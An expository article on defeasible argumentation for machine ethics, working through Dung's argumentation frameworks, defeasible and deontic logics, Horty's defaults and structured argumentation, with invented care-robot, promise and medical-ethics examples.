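# Defeasible argumentation for machine ethics, and how its verdicts are attributed to individual arguments

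## Duties that admit exceptions and how argumentation frameworks model them

Defeasible argumentation is a way of reasoning in which a conclusion holds by default but is withdrawn if there is a good enough counterargument. Some machine ethics researchers use it to let a computer or robot work out what it ought to do from moral principles that have exceptions. The machine stores each principle, applied to the case at hand, as an argument, records which arguments attack which, and acts on the arguments that survive. Because people can inspect this record, they can later try to identify the arguments a verdict depends on, a task called attribution.

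### What machine ethics tries to build

Machine ethics seeks to give computers and robots the ability to make moral decisions. In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit distinguish this concern with what machines themselves do from computer ethics, which is about what people do with their computers. In one of their examples, Colin Allen drove from Texas to California and tried to buy fuel with a credit card, but the card company's computer had flagged his account because no trail of purchases led across the country. A phone call fixed this, but an automated medical system that refused someone an operation would pose the same kind of problem with far more at stake.

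Machine ethics aims to build "artificial moral agents". *Artificial morality* (2005), by Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach, requires only that these agents act as if they were moral agents. Engineers can pursue that aim without first settling whether a machine could have a mind.

The same paper is the usual reference for dividing the field into three families. In a top-down system, a designer writes the moral rules by hand in a symbolic language. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) cites as examples an attempt to write the "laws" of several ethical systems as a logic program, and Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor". People can read such rules and follow the decisions they produce, but the designer has to foresee every way in which context might matter. Allen and colleagues add that the principles philosophers propose often recommend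 incompatible actions, or none, and that some look impossible to compute because the consequences of an action never end.

Bottom-up systems learn from data instead. The best-known is Delphi, a neural network trained on human moral judgements (1.7 million, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026)). This approach removes the need to write rules down, but nobody can say with confidence which rules the network has learned, and *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) reports the complaint that such models offer no transparent justification for their outputs. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) reports a more philosophical objection, that a purely bottom-up system infers "ought" from "is". An act is not wrong just because most people call it wrong. This objection seems strong against anyone who claims that the learned judgements are correct, but weaker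 against someone who only wants a machine whose behaviour most people would tolerate. Training by reward has a related problem. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), putting numbers on outcomes tends to commit the designer, intentionally or not, to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong.

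Hybrid systems combine the two. In GenEth, by Michael and Susan Anderson, ethicists name the morally relevant features of a domain and decide a set of cases, and a program then derives general principles about which features matter more. Hybrids do not always keep the strengths of both approaches, and *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* notes that critics have found some of them both rigid and opaque. Argumentation can belong to the first family or the third. Its arguments are symbolic and readable in both, but either people write the rules and weights or a program learns them from cases.

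### Why moral rules resist exceptionless statement

Anyone who writes moral rules by hand soon runs into exceptions. "Keep your promises" is a good rule, but Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, points out that a person who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose may break the appointment to prevent a serious accident. Immanuel Kant held that some duties, notoriously the duty not to lie, admit no exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) gives Ross's counterexample that it is surely permissible to lie to a would-be murderer who asks where your friend is.

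Ross thought the utilitarians of his day gave the wrong reason for breaking the promise, namely that doing so produces more good. Suppose he could do exactly as much good by keeping a promise as by helping someone to whom he had promised nothing. If only the amount of good counted, he should be indifferent, but he would not hesitate to keep the promise.

Ross calls an act a prima facie duty if it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty proper if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. He admitted that the phrase is unfortunate, because it suggests a duty that only appears to exist at first sight. He meant something that is really present in the situation and counts for or against the act. He listed duties of fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence (not harming others), but did not claim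 the list was complete. He held that the duty not to harm people is more stringent than the duty to do them good, and that promises normally come before benevolence, unless the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial.

Ross's theory is only partly helpful to a programmer. Allen and colleagues note that engineers already distinguish hard constraints, which a system must never violate, from soft ones, which it may stretch in pursuit of other goals, and that this distinction matches the one between absolute and prima facie duties. But the theory gives no decision procedure, because Ross denied that any principle leads from the prima facie duties to the verdict on a particular act. He compared that judgement to judging a poem, where no one deduces the beauty of the whole from a list of beauties and defects. He also insisted that a duty remains when another overrides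 it, so someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve distress still recognises the duty to keep the promise.

### Conclusions that new information can overturn

People apply a moral rule by default and withdraw the conclusion when they learn of a reason to. They can do this without a list of the rule's exceptions. Writing the exceptions into the rule is difficult because the list has no obvious end.

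*Computational Argumentation*, a university course reader (Prakken, 2025), illustrates this with a dispute about whether a newspaper may report on a politician's illness. The first speaker argues that it may not, because health is a private matter and the politician objects to publication. Her opponent accepts the privacy principle but rejects the conclusion, because the politician is a cabinet minister, the illness might affect his work, and newspapers may publish whatever has public significance. The first speaker grants all of this but replies that the illness is unlikely to affect the minister's work, and that privacy takes priority in such cases.

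Her conclusion was warranted at the start, lost its warrant after the reply, and regained it at the end, although neither speaker withdrew a premise. Standard deductive logic cannot reproduce this because it is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. An opponent who accepts the premises therefore cannot consistently dispute the conclusion. Reasoning in which added information can remove a conclusion is non-monotonic.

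A defender of deductive logic could answer that the opponent has implicitly reinterpreted the privacy principle as never having meant "always". Prakken concedes that this is sometimes the better analysis. But for rules of thumb, whose users never had a complete list of exceptions in mind, it seems more natural to treat the reply as new evidence against a default. On this view, new information never turns an argument into a non-argument. It can only add stronger counterarguments.

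### Dung's argumentation frameworks

The standard mathematical treatment is Dung's (1995) *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs (X, Y), each meaning that X attacks Y. One can draw the arguments as dots and the attacks as arrows. Dung deliberately ignored the content and internal structure of the arguments, so the theory applies to any subject in which arguments conflict.

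A set S of arguments is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S. S defends an argument X if every argument that attacks X is attacked by some member of S. Dung calls such an X "acceptable with respect to" S. S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. Someone could therefore hold an admissible set as a position without contradicting herself, and could answer every objection in the framework.

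In Dung's opening example, two people whose countries are at war are arguing. The first says that her government cannot negotiate with one that does not recognise it. The second replies that her government does not recognise his either. These two arguments attack each other, and neither speaker prevails. The first then adds that his government is a terrorist one, which would justify withholding recognition. This third argument attacks the second, and nothing attacks it. The first speaker's two arguments now form an admissible set, and the second speaker's argument has no defence. Dung set out to formalise the everyday principle that whoever has the last word wins the argument.

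A semantics is a rule that picks out, from the attacks alone, which sets of arguments to accept. Dung calls these sets extensions. An equivalent method gives every argument one of three labels: in (accepted), out (rejected) or undecided. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin (2011), in *An introduction to argumentation semantics*, state the basic conditions:

- An argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out. An argument with no attackers is therefore in.
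- An argument is out exactly when at least one of its attackers is in.
- Any other argument is undecided.

Labellings that meet these conditions correspond one to one with Dung's complete extensions. A framework can have several complete extensions, and the other semantics differ in which of these they keep.

### One dilemma under four semantics

In an invented case, someone has carelessly promised two friends on opposite sides of town that she will help each of them move house at noon. Argument A is that she should go to the first friend because she promised to, and argument B is that she should go to the second for the same reason. Each argument attacks the other, and nothing else distinguishes them. In the table, D(S) is the set of arguments that S defends, and ∅ is the empty set.

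| Semantics | Which sets it accepts | Result for A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | Conflict-free sets that contain exactly the arguments they defend, so S = D(S) | ∅, {A} and {B} |
| Grounded | The smallest complete set | ∅ |
| Preferred | Admissible sets that no larger admissible set contains | {A} and {B} |
| Stable | Conflict-free sets that attack every argument outside them | {A} and {B} |

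The set {A} is admissible because A attacks its own attacker and so defends itself, and {B} is admissible for the same reason. The grounded semantics accepts only arguments whose defence goes back to an unattacked argument, so this self-defence is not enough. Every argument here has an attacker, so both promises are left undecided. The preferred semantics gives two coherent but opposite answers, one with A in and B out, and the other with B in and A out.

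The grounded answer leaves a tie undecided, which is attractive where a wrong choice does harm and a human is available to decide. But it gives no guidance when guidance matters most, and doing nothing at noon breaks both promises. The preferred answer gives the machine something to do, provided that a further rule selects among the extensions. Baroni and colleagues stress that deriving a single status for each argument from several labellings is a separate, nontrivial step. A cautious rule accepts only arguments that are labelled in under every preferred labelling, while a permissive rule accepts any argument that is labelled in under at least one.

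Even the cautious rule can accept an argument that the grounded semantics leaves undecided. We can add argument C, that she is tired and should stay at home, which both A and B attack. We can also add D, that she will be driving and should fill the tank, which C attacks. Whether A or B is accepted, C is out and D is in, so D belongs to both preferred extensions, but the grounded semantics leaves all four arguments undecided. That looks too cautious here, because she ought to fill the tank while she works out where to go.

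The stable semantics has a different weakness, since it sometimes yields no extension. If three arguments attack one another in a circle, no conflict-free set attacks everything outside itself, so no stable extension exists. Preferred and grounded extensions always exist, although in the circle of three both are empty. Dung also proved that every stable extension is preferred, every preferred extension is complete, and every complete extension contains the grounded one.

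### Three ways to attack an argument

Dung's theory takes a list of attacks as given. Drawing up that list requires looking inside the arguments, which can be attacked in three places. Prakken uses the stock example of Tweety, who flies because she is a bird. An attack on a premise, which Prakken calls undermining, denies that Tweety is a bird. A rebuttal denies the conclusion with a competing argument, such as that Tweety is a penguin and so does not fly. An undercut denies that the premise supports the conclusion in this case, without denying either one. For example, if someone infers that an object is red because it looks red, learning that a red lamp is shining on it undercuts the inference. The object may still be red, but its look is no longer a reason to think so.

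Only defeasible arguments can be rebutted or undercut. In a deductively valid argument, the premises guarantee the conclusion, so a critic must attack a premise instead.

An attack can also fail. Two arguments with contradictory conclusions rebut each other, but one may be stronger, and Prakken reserves the word "defeat" for an attack by an argument that is not weaker than its target. The arrows in a framework built this way represent the successful attacks. Deciding which attacks succeed takes a good deal of the moral judgement that Ross thought no principle could replace, and the semantics only determines what follows from those decisions.

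### The care robot

For years, machine ethics researchers have used medication for elderly patients as a test case. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes EthEl, a program that reminds a patient to take her medicine while taking ethical duties into account. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) mentions an elder-care robot under development that must weigh many prima facie duties. The example below is invented and uses the same setting, but it is much simpler than either system.

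A care robot notices that a patient has missed a dose and has to decide whether to alert a nurse. Four arguments bear on the question:

- V: missed doses ought to be reported, so alert the nurse.
- P: the patient asked for privacy, so do not alert the nurse.
- R: the missed dose endangers her life, which suspends her request.
- F: she signed a form authorising alerts.

V and P have contradictory conclusions, so each rebuts the other. The example gives privacy priority over the general duty to report, so only P's attack on V succeeds. R and F both attack P and are most naturally read as undercuts, because both are consistent with the patient having asked for privacy. Under R, her request has no force in an emergency, and under F, it does not extend to alerts she has authorised. (A log entry showing that a different patient had made the request would instead attack P's premise.) The attacks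 are therefore (P, V), (R, P) and (F, P).

The grounded extension comes from starting with the empty set and repeatedly adding whatever the current set defends:

1. Nothing attacks R or F, so they need no defence. D(∅) = {R, F}, and both are in.
2. R and F each attack P, so P is out.
3. P is the only attacker of V, and R and F attack P, so they defend V. D({R, F}) = {R, F, V}, and V is in.
4. D({R, F, V}) = {R, F, V}. Nothing new comes in, and the procedure stops.

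R, F and V are in, P is out, and the robot alerts the nurse. Because the arrows form no cycle, {R, F, V} is the only complete extension. It is also preferred and stable, so the choice of semantics makes no difference.

Suppose instead that the robot learns of the arguments one at a time. With V alone, it alerts the nurse. Once P is added, P is in, V is out, and the robot stays silent. Adding R puts P out and V back in, an effect called reinstatement, so the verdict is again to alert the nurse. Adding F last changes nothing. The priority of privacy matters only at the second stage. Without it, V and P would attack each other and both would be undecided. Once R or F is present, P is out with or without the priority.

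At the second stage V is out, but Ross would say that the duty to report the missed dose still exists and has only been overridden. Alcaraz and colleagues likewise remark that an outweighed reason keeps its normative force. Numerical weights can record the difference between an overridden duty and an absent one, which the three labels cannot. In the final verdict, R and F are each enough to put P out, so deleting either one and recomputing leaves the alert in place, even though the alert depends on at least one of them being present.

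## Deriving obligations with defeasible rules

In the care robot example, the four arguments and the priority of privacy over reporting were given in advance. A working program has to derive its conclusions from stored rules and the facts of the case, and defeasible logic is one of the simplest formalisms for doing this. It uses proof conditions, rather than explicit arguments and attacks, to determine whether the rules support a conclusion well enough. It can still be translated into arguments, and *A Deontic Argumentation Framework based on Deontic Defeasible Logic*, by Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret, presents an argumentation system that corresponds to a version of the logic designed for obligations.

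### Facts, rules and priorities

Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, define a defeasible theory as a triple (F, R, >). F is a finite set of facts, R is a finite set of rules, and > is a superiority relation, which records which rules overrule which. Each rule has a label, a set of antecedents (possibly empty) and a conclusion. There are three kinds of rule:

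- A strict rule, A → q, makes its conclusion indisputable whenever its antecedents are. "Emus are birds" is an example.
- A defeasible rule, A ⇒ q, supports its conclusion unless there is contrary evidence that is not inferior. "Birds typically fly" is an example.
- A defeater, A ⇝ q, cannot establish q. It can only block the opposite conclusion. Learning that a bird is heavy may be a reason not to conclude that it flies, without being enough to conclude that it doesn't.

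If r > s, then r overrules s when both apply and their conclusions contradict each other. A designer can also declare a priority between rules whose conclusions don't conflict, but it doesn't change what can be derived.

### When a conclusion is provable

Let ∼q stand for the opposite of q, so that ∼p is ¬p and ∼¬p is p. The logic attaches one of four tags to a statement. +Δq means that q is definitely provable, and +∂q means that it is defeasibly provable. −Δq means that q can be shown not to be definitely provable, and −∂q means that it can be shown not to be defeasibly provable.

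Definite proofs use only facts and strict rules. +Δq holds if q is a fact, or if some strict rule for q has only definitely provable antecedents. −Δq holds if q is not a fact and every strict rule for q has at least one antecedent a for which −Δa holds. −Δq therefore requires more than the absence of a proof of q. If the theory contains only the rule p → p, then p has no proof, but neither does −Δp, because proving −Δp would require having already proved it.

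Anything definitely provable is also defeasibly provable. Otherwise, +∂q requires three conditions:

1. Some strict or defeasible rule for q applies, meaning that +∂a holds for each of its antecedents a.
2. The opposite of q is not definitely provable: −Δ∼q.
3. Every rule s for ∼q, including any defeater, fails in one of two ways. Either −∂a holds for some antecedent a of s, or an applicable strict or defeasible rule t for q overrules it, so that t > s.

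−∂q holds if −Δq holds and at least one of the three conditions demonstrably fails.

Antoniou and colleagues illustrate the third condition with the platypus. Monotremes and furry animals are typically mammals, while animals that lay eggs or have bills typically are not. The monotreme rule overrules the egg rule, and the fur rule overrules the bill rule. The platypus is therefore provably a mammal, because each rule against that conclusion is weaker than a rule in favour, even though no single rule in favour beats both rules against. If two applicable rules contradict each other and neither has priority, neither conclusion is provable. The grounded semantics likewise accepts neither side of such a tie.

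Defeaters behave less like Dung's attacks. In another of Antoniou and colleagues' examples, birds usually fly, penguins don't, and genetically altered penguins might. The penguin rule overrules the bird rule, and a defeater about altered penguins overrules the penguin rule. This doesn't bring the bird rule back into force the way R restored the duty to report in the care robot example, because only strict and defeasible rules can answer an attack under condition 3. It therefore remains open whether the altered penguin flies.

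Encoding R as a defeater in the same way would therefore leave the robot with no duty to alert the nurse. One remedy is to split the privacy rule into two rules. The first says that the patient's request normally puts a privacy claim in force, and the second says that such a claim normally means the robot should not alert anyone. In an emergency, a defeater can block the first rule. The second rule's antecedent then cannot be proved, so nothing opposes the duty to report.

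### Horty's oughts as defaults

These conditions apply to rules about duties as well as rules about penguins. The philosopher John Horty developed the connection with duties systematically in his 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults*. For Horty, a reason is the premise of a default rule, and what someone ought to do depends on which defaults survive conflict with the others. He used default logic, a different formalism, in which a set of defaults can support several alternative sets of conclusions.

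Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, restate his definitions and apply them to a delivery robot. A default theory is a triple ⟨W, D, <⟩, where W contains what is known, D contains defaults of the form X → Y, and δ < δ′ means that δ′ has the higher priority. A scenario is any subset S of D. Relative to a scenario, a default can be:

- triggered, if W together with the conclusions of S entails its premise;
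- conflicted, if W together with the conclusions of S entails the negation of its conclusion;
- defeated, if a triggered default of higher priority has a conclusion that contradicts its own, given W.

A default is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A proper scenario contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it, and an extension is everything that follows from W and the conclusions of a proper scenario.

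A delivery robot has to cross a narrow bridge. If a person is on the bridge, the robot should wait, because it would otherwise push them into the water (δ₁). If a person is drowning, the robot should rescue them (δ₂). Suppose both situations arise at once, the robot cannot both wait and attempt the rescue, and δ₂ has higher priority (δ₁ < δ₂). Both defaults are triggered, but δ₂ defeats δ₁, so {δ₂} is the only proper scenario and the robot ought to attempt the rescue. Without this priority, {δ₁} and {δ₂} would both be proper scenarios.

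Horty offers two ways to derive obligations from such a tie, as Thomason explains in a review also titled *Reasons as Defaults*. On the first, an act is obligatory if at least one extension supports it, so the robot ought to wait and also ought to rescue, which is a genuine moral conflict. On the second, an act is obligatory only if every extension supports it. The robot then has neither duty on its own, but it still ought to "wait or rescue", since this follows from both extensions. Thomason considers both readings viable. Neither determines which act the robot should perform, and Baum and colleagues have it choose one proper scenario at random.

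### Putting obligations inside the rules

Dennis and Perea del Olmo (2021), in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, adopt Horty's idea that a simple ought, such as "you ought to get vaccinated", holds by default. They combine it with the defeasible logic of Antoniou and colleagues, mainly because it translates naturally into the programming language Prolog. The use of Prolog goes back to the first implementation of a defeasible logic, d-Prolog, according to *Defeasible Reasoning via Datalog¬* (2021). Defeasible logic also runs efficiently. Antoniou and colleagues mention a program that can handle hundreds of thousands of defeasible rules, and the title of another paper, *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, gives the theoretical reason.

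In the robot example, the defaults have ordinary conclusions such as "wait", and obligations appear only when someone interprets the extensions. Dennis and Perea del Olmo instead write obligations into the rules. O(c, l) means that c ought to do l, and a simple ought is a rule with no antecedents. Rules for obligations cannot be strict, so every derived obligation can be defeated. An obligation can be the antecedent of another rule, for example that a doctor who ought to examine a patient ought to obtain consent. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) calls such an antecedent a deontic condition, as opposed to a factual condition such as the patient being in danger.

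Writing obligations this way creates a new kind of contradiction. The negation of O(c, l) is ¬O(c, l), which means that c has no duty to do l. But O(c, l) also conflicts with O(c, ¬l), which means that c ought not to do l. The original proof conditions treat O(c, l) and O(c, ¬l) as unrelated, so a program could prove both that a doctor ought to operate and that the doctor ought not to. Dennis and Perea del Olmo call O(c, ¬l) the ought complement of O(c, l) and add a fourth condition, which repeats condition 3 for the ought complement. A program can now prove O(c, l) only if every rule for O(c, ¬l) is inapplicable or loses to a stronger applicable rule for O(c, l).

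They leave the formal proof that this excludes contradictory obligations to further work. An argument that Antoniou and colleagues use for ordinary contradictions seems to carry over. Suppose that rules proved both O(c, l) and O(c, ¬l). Each applicable rule on either side would need a stronger applicable rule on the other side to overrule it, and that rule would need a still stronger one against it. With finitely many rules, this can continue only if the priorities form a cycle, and a sensible theory contains no such cycle.

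The protection still has two gaps. The fourth condition applies only to rules, so if a designer enters O(c, l) as a fact, a rule can still establish O(c, ¬l) as well. The condition also covers only exact negations. "Help the first friend at noon" and "help the second friend at noon" are not negations of each other, so the careless promiser from the earlier dilemma would get both duties. Horty's theory detects that conflict if W records that she cannot do both. In defeasible logic, the designer has to add rules under which a promise to one friend also counts against helping the other.

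The definition also errs in the opposite direction by making "no duty to do l" and "no duty to refrain from l" ought complements, although both are true of anything optional. A rule for one can therefore block the other for no good reason.

### Covid-19 rules for two people

Dennis and Perea del Olmo first tried the system on simplified pandemic rules. Everyone ought to get vaccinated (o1) and wear a face mask (o2). A health contraindication removes the duty to get vaccinated (d1), and a mask exemption removes the duty to wear one (d2). Unvaccinated people ought not to go to work (d3) or to the pub (d4). A defeater blocks the work ban for key workers (df1). The priorities are d1 > o1, d2 > o2 and df1 > d3.

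Neither Ms C nor Ms L is vaccinated. Ms C is also a key worker and has a health contraindication. Nothing else is known about Ms L.

| Possible duty | Ms C | Ms L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get vaccinated | No: d1 overrules o1 | Yes, by o1 |
| Wear a face mask | Yes, by o2 | Yes, by o2 |
| Stay away from work | No: df1 blocks d3 | Yes, by d3 |
| Stay away from the pub | Yes, by d4 | Yes, by d4 |

The program can prove that Ms C has no duty to get vaccinated, because d1 is a defeasible rule. It fails to prove that she ought to stay away from work, but it doesn't prove that she has no such duty, because df1 is only a defeater. This difference doesn't affect a list of her duties, but it would matter to an employer who asked whether she is positively exempt.

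The example also shows why someone might prefer this format to ordinary conditionals. Because the exemptions are separate rules, officials could add another without rewriting the duty to get vaccinated. Dennis and Perea del Olmo think this also makes the rules easier for non-specialists to follow, but they did not test that on anyone.

### Mrs A refuses treatment

The second case comes from the literature on nursing ethics. Mrs A is 88 and lives alone. Her haemoglobin has fallen from 12 to 4 in six months, possibly because of bleeding in her stomach, which would be fatal if untreated. The doctors need to examine her before they can treat her, and she refuses. Her anaemia may also have impaired her ability to decide. The rules are:

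- Low haemoglobin indicates anaemia (d1), anaemia indicates stomach bleeding (d2), and stomach bleeding leads to death (d3).
- If the patient will otherwise die, the doctor ought to treat her (d5). A doctor who ought to treat her ought to examine her (d4), and a doctor who ought to do either ought to obtain consent (d10, d11).
- An anaemic patient is not in her right mind (d7), but a patient with a living will is (d8), and d8 > d7.
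- If the patient is not in her right mind, the doctor ought to consult her next of kin (d9), and she does not count as refusing consent (d6).
- If the patient refuses an action, the defeater df1 counts in favour of a duty not to perform it. It has priority over d4, d5, d9, d10 and d11, and d6 has priority over it.

The medical and moral steps use the same defeasible reasoning. The duty to treat Mrs A depends as much on a default about what usually causes anaemia as on any principle about saving lives.

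In the first variation, Mrs A has not refused anything, so the defeater df1 does not apply and d5 determines the outcome. The doctor ought to treat her, and therefore also to examine her and obtain consent. By d7 and d9, the doctor also ought to consult the next of kin.

In the second variation, she refuses treatment. Dennis and Perea del Olmo report that the four recommendations stay the same, because her anaemia casts doubt on her capacity. The deciding rule is meant to be d6, which cancels a patient's refusal if she is not in her right mind.

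However, the published proof conditions do not give this result. The refusal is listed among the facts, which makes it definitely provable, so condition 2 prevents d6 from establishing the opposite. The refusal therefore stands, and df1 applies. The priority of d6 over df1 has no effect, because the conclusion of d6 concerns consent and that of df1 concerns treatment, so they do not contradict each other. Since df1 applies, the duty to treat fails, and the duties to examine and obtain consent fail with it. Only d9 remains, so the doctor ought only to consult the next of kin. Presumably the program differs in some way from the published definitions or rules. The published conditions arguably lead to better advice, since in the reported output the doctor treats a woman who refused treatment, whatever her daughter says.

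A designer can get the reported result by entering Mrs A's words as the fact and adding a default that saying no normally counts as refusing consent. Rule d6 directly contradicts this default and can overrule it, so df1 no longer applies and all four recommendations return. This is the same technique as splitting the care robot's privacy rule.

In the third variation, Mrs A has also refused through a living will, and d8 overrules d7. She therefore counts as being in her right mind, and neither d6 nor d9 applies. Her refusal stands, df1 blocks the duty to treat, and the program recommends nothing, as Dennis and Perea del Olmo report.

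This lack of a conclusion is weaker than what most people would want from a patient's valid refusal. Because df1 is a defeater, the program cannot conclude that the doctor ought not to treat Mrs A. Changing df1 to a defeasible rule would produce that prohibition. Rule d8 is also a simplification, since a living will is evidence of what she wanted when she was well, not of her current capacity.

### Order, means and ends

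The recommendations are unordered. In the first variation, the doctor ought to obtain consent and ought to examine Mrs A, but the output does not show that consent comes first, or that the duty to examine lapses if she refuses. Dennis and Perea del Olmo considered making consent an antecedent of the duty to examine. This would have required a separate rule for seeking consent, which would not capture that the doctor has to seek consent because an examination is due. A reviewer suggested adding time points to the statements. Dennis and Perea del Olmo accept that this could work but worry that it would make the rules harder for stakeholders to read.

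Dennis and Perea del Olmo met another problem when they tried to formalise the debate about vaccine passports. Suppose that a government ought to enable international travel, and that introducing vaccine passports would enable it. The system cannot infer that the government ought to introduce them. They suggest that the logic should allow this inference, from O(P, Y) and X → Y to O(P, X).

As it stands, that principle yields too many obligations. Abolishing all border checks would also enable travel, so the principle would make that obligatory too. If these derived duties are defeasible, a stronger duty to protect public health can overrule the bad ones. But if two means are both harmless and either would be enough, the government would still have a duty to adopt both.

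No direct successor to this system appears to close either gap. Baum and colleagues come closest on means and ends. They treat an obligatory type of action as the set of all sequences of basic actions that would carry it out from the current state. The robot's next move must then be the first step of at least one of these sequences. If it ought to rescue someone, it may take any route that gets there and has no duty to take a particular one, which avoids the excess of duties. Each sequence also fixes the order of its steps, so a designer could in principle admit only those in which consent comes before an examination. But Baum and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied the suitable first steps for every state, and they left evaluation to future work.

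An older tool for timing is the temporal modal defeasible logic that Riveret developed in his doctoral dissertation. It was designed for legal reasoning by agents in changing environments, not for medical cases like this one. Thomason doubts that the remaining difficulty is only technical, because forming subgoals involves desires and judgements of feasibility as well as norms, and he thinks nobody understands very well how these interact. He adds that a planner cannot simply keep what all its alternative plans have in common, because the common part may not be a coherent plan.

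Dennis and Perea del Olmo also acknowledge that the verdicts of any system with hand-written rules are only as ethical as its rules and priorities. In Mrs A's case, whether the doctor should heed her refusal depends on d7, a default under which every anaemic patient lacks capacity unless she has a living will. Many doctors would reject that rule. Dennis and Perea del Olmo suggest learning the priorities, and perhaps the defeaters, from the consensus of ethicists, as GenEth does, and letting stakeholders revise them after deployment.

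## Building arguments for obligations and deciding which attacks succeed

Unlike defeasible logic, structured argumentation explicitly represents the arguments for and against each conclusion. A program builds each argument by chaining rules together, starting from the facts of the case. Whether one argument attacks another depends on what they assume and conclude, and Dung's semantics then determines which arguments to accept.

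### The ASPIC+ recipe

ASPIC+ is a standard framework of this kind, named after a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, describe it as a framework for specifying systems and not a system itself, because the designer supplies most of the parts:

- strict and defeasible rules, as in defeasible logic;
- premises, divided into axioms, which nobody can attack, and ordinary premises, which are uncertain;
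- names for the defeasible rules, so that an argument can conclude that a particular rule does not apply;
- a preference ordering over arguments.

Every premise is an argument for itself. When the conclusions of some arguments match the antecedents of a rule, applying the rule gives a larger argument, and the arguments it was built from are its sub-arguments.

The care robot's four arguments are easy to build this way. Suppose that under rule d1 a missed dose ought to be reported, and under d2 the robot ought not to alert anyone if the patient has asked for privacy. V applies d1 and P applies d2, so they rebut each other. R takes two steps, from the missed dose to a danger to the patient's life, and from that danger to the conclusion that d2 does not apply. F reaches the same conclusion in one step from the signed form. R and F therefore undercut P, which reinstates V.

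An attack on a sub-argument also attacks every argument built on it. If a pharmacist's note suggests that missing this dose is harmless, the argument from the note rebuts R at its intermediate conclusion that missing the dose is dangerous. The rebuttal fails only if the sub-argument for that conclusion is strictly preferred to the argument from the note. The same test applies to attacks on ordinary premises, but undercuts succeed regardless of preferences.

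The program has to compare the note with the sub-argument of R that it attacks. If it compared the note with R as a whole, a very strong final rule could let R survive even though its sub-argument had failed. The robot would then set aside the patient's request because of a danger it no longer had an acceptable argument for. Modgil and Prakken report that earlier frameworks, which recorded only that one argument attacks another, can produce this error.

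Assumption-based argumentation puts all the uncertainty into the premises. It has a language, a set of rules, a set of assumptions, and a contrary for each assumption. An argument derives a conclusion from some assumptions. If that conclusion is the contrary of an assumption, the argument attacks any argument that uses that assumption. The privacy rule would get an extra antecedent, the assumption that the request is in force, and R would derive the contrary, that the request has lapsed. *ABA+* (2016) adds a preference ordering.

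This is simpler because it requires defining only one kind of attack. Modgil and Prakken discuss a similar proposal, which keeps every rule deductive and adds premises such as "witnesses normally speak the truth". They note that some critics find its results counterintuitive, and see merit in modelling how people actually jump to conclusions and argue for contradictory ones.

### Detaching obligations from conditional norms

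Neither recipe is specifically about obligations. Beirlaen and Straßer (2018), in *A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations*, start from facts, constraints and conditional obligations, and ask which unconditional obligations follow. In their notation, A ⇒ B means that if A, then B is prima facie obligatory. □A means that A is settled, so that nobody can now change it, and OA means that A is obligatory all things considered. A settled fact is an argument with no steps. The program can build an argument for an obligation in four ways:

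- Factual detachment: the fact A and the norm A ⇒ B give OB.
- Deontic detachment: an argument for OA and the norm A ⇒ B give OB.
- Aggregation: arguments for OA and OB give O(A and B).
- Weakening: if it is settled that A implies B, an argument for OA gives OB.

There are two kinds of attack. In a conflict attack, an argument for O¬A attacks an argument for OA and every larger argument that contains it. In a fact attack, a settled fact attacks any argument whose obligations nobody can jointly meet, and nothing attacks the fact itself.

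Weakening lets this framework detect a conflict that Dennis and Perea del Olmo's logic missed. The careless promiser ought to help her first friend at noon. It is settled that she cannot help both friends, so she ought not to help the second. That conclusion attacks the argument for helping the second friend, and the same reasoning starting from the second friend attacks the argument for helping the first.

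Fact attacks also stop one conflict from spreading to other arguments. The program could combine "help the first friend" with "do not help the first friend" to derive any obligation, including an obligation not to fill the tank of her car. That argument would attack the good argument for filling the tank. But it is a fact that nobody can both help and not help the friend, so a fact attack removes the bad argument and defends the good one.

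Beirlaen and Straßer then apply the grounded semantics and interpret the surviving conclusions as all-things-considered obligations in Ross's sense. The norms supply only prima facie duties, and a duty becomes binding when its argument can be defended against every objection that can be built from the facts and norms. They prove that the resulting obligations are consistent with one another and include everything that follows logically from them.

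The basic framework provably accepts an argument only if settled facts defeat all its attackers. If two duties clash and the settled facts rule out neither, both fail, so someone who promised to help two friends but can help only one has no duty to help either. The framework needs priorities to break such ties.

### What to do after breaking a rule

A contrary-to-duty obligation is an obligation that comes into force when someone breaks another one. Beirlaen and Straßer use a familiar example about a house. There ought not to be a dog. If there is no dog, there ought not to be a warning sign, and if there is a dog, there ought to be one. It is settled that there is a dog, perhaps because the owner refuses to part with it. The program can build these arguments:

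- a₁: there is a dog, and this is settled.
- a₂: there ought not to be a dog.
- a₃: there ought not to be a sign, by deontic detachment from a₂.
- a₄: there ought to be a sign, by factual detachment from the dog.

Arguments a₃ and a₄ attack each other, and without other arguments both would be undecided. But a₁ attacks a₂, because nobody can now bring it about that there is no dog, so a₁ also attacks a₃, which contains a₂. Nothing attacks a₁, so it is in. That makes a₂ and a₃ out and a₄ in, so there ought to be a sign.

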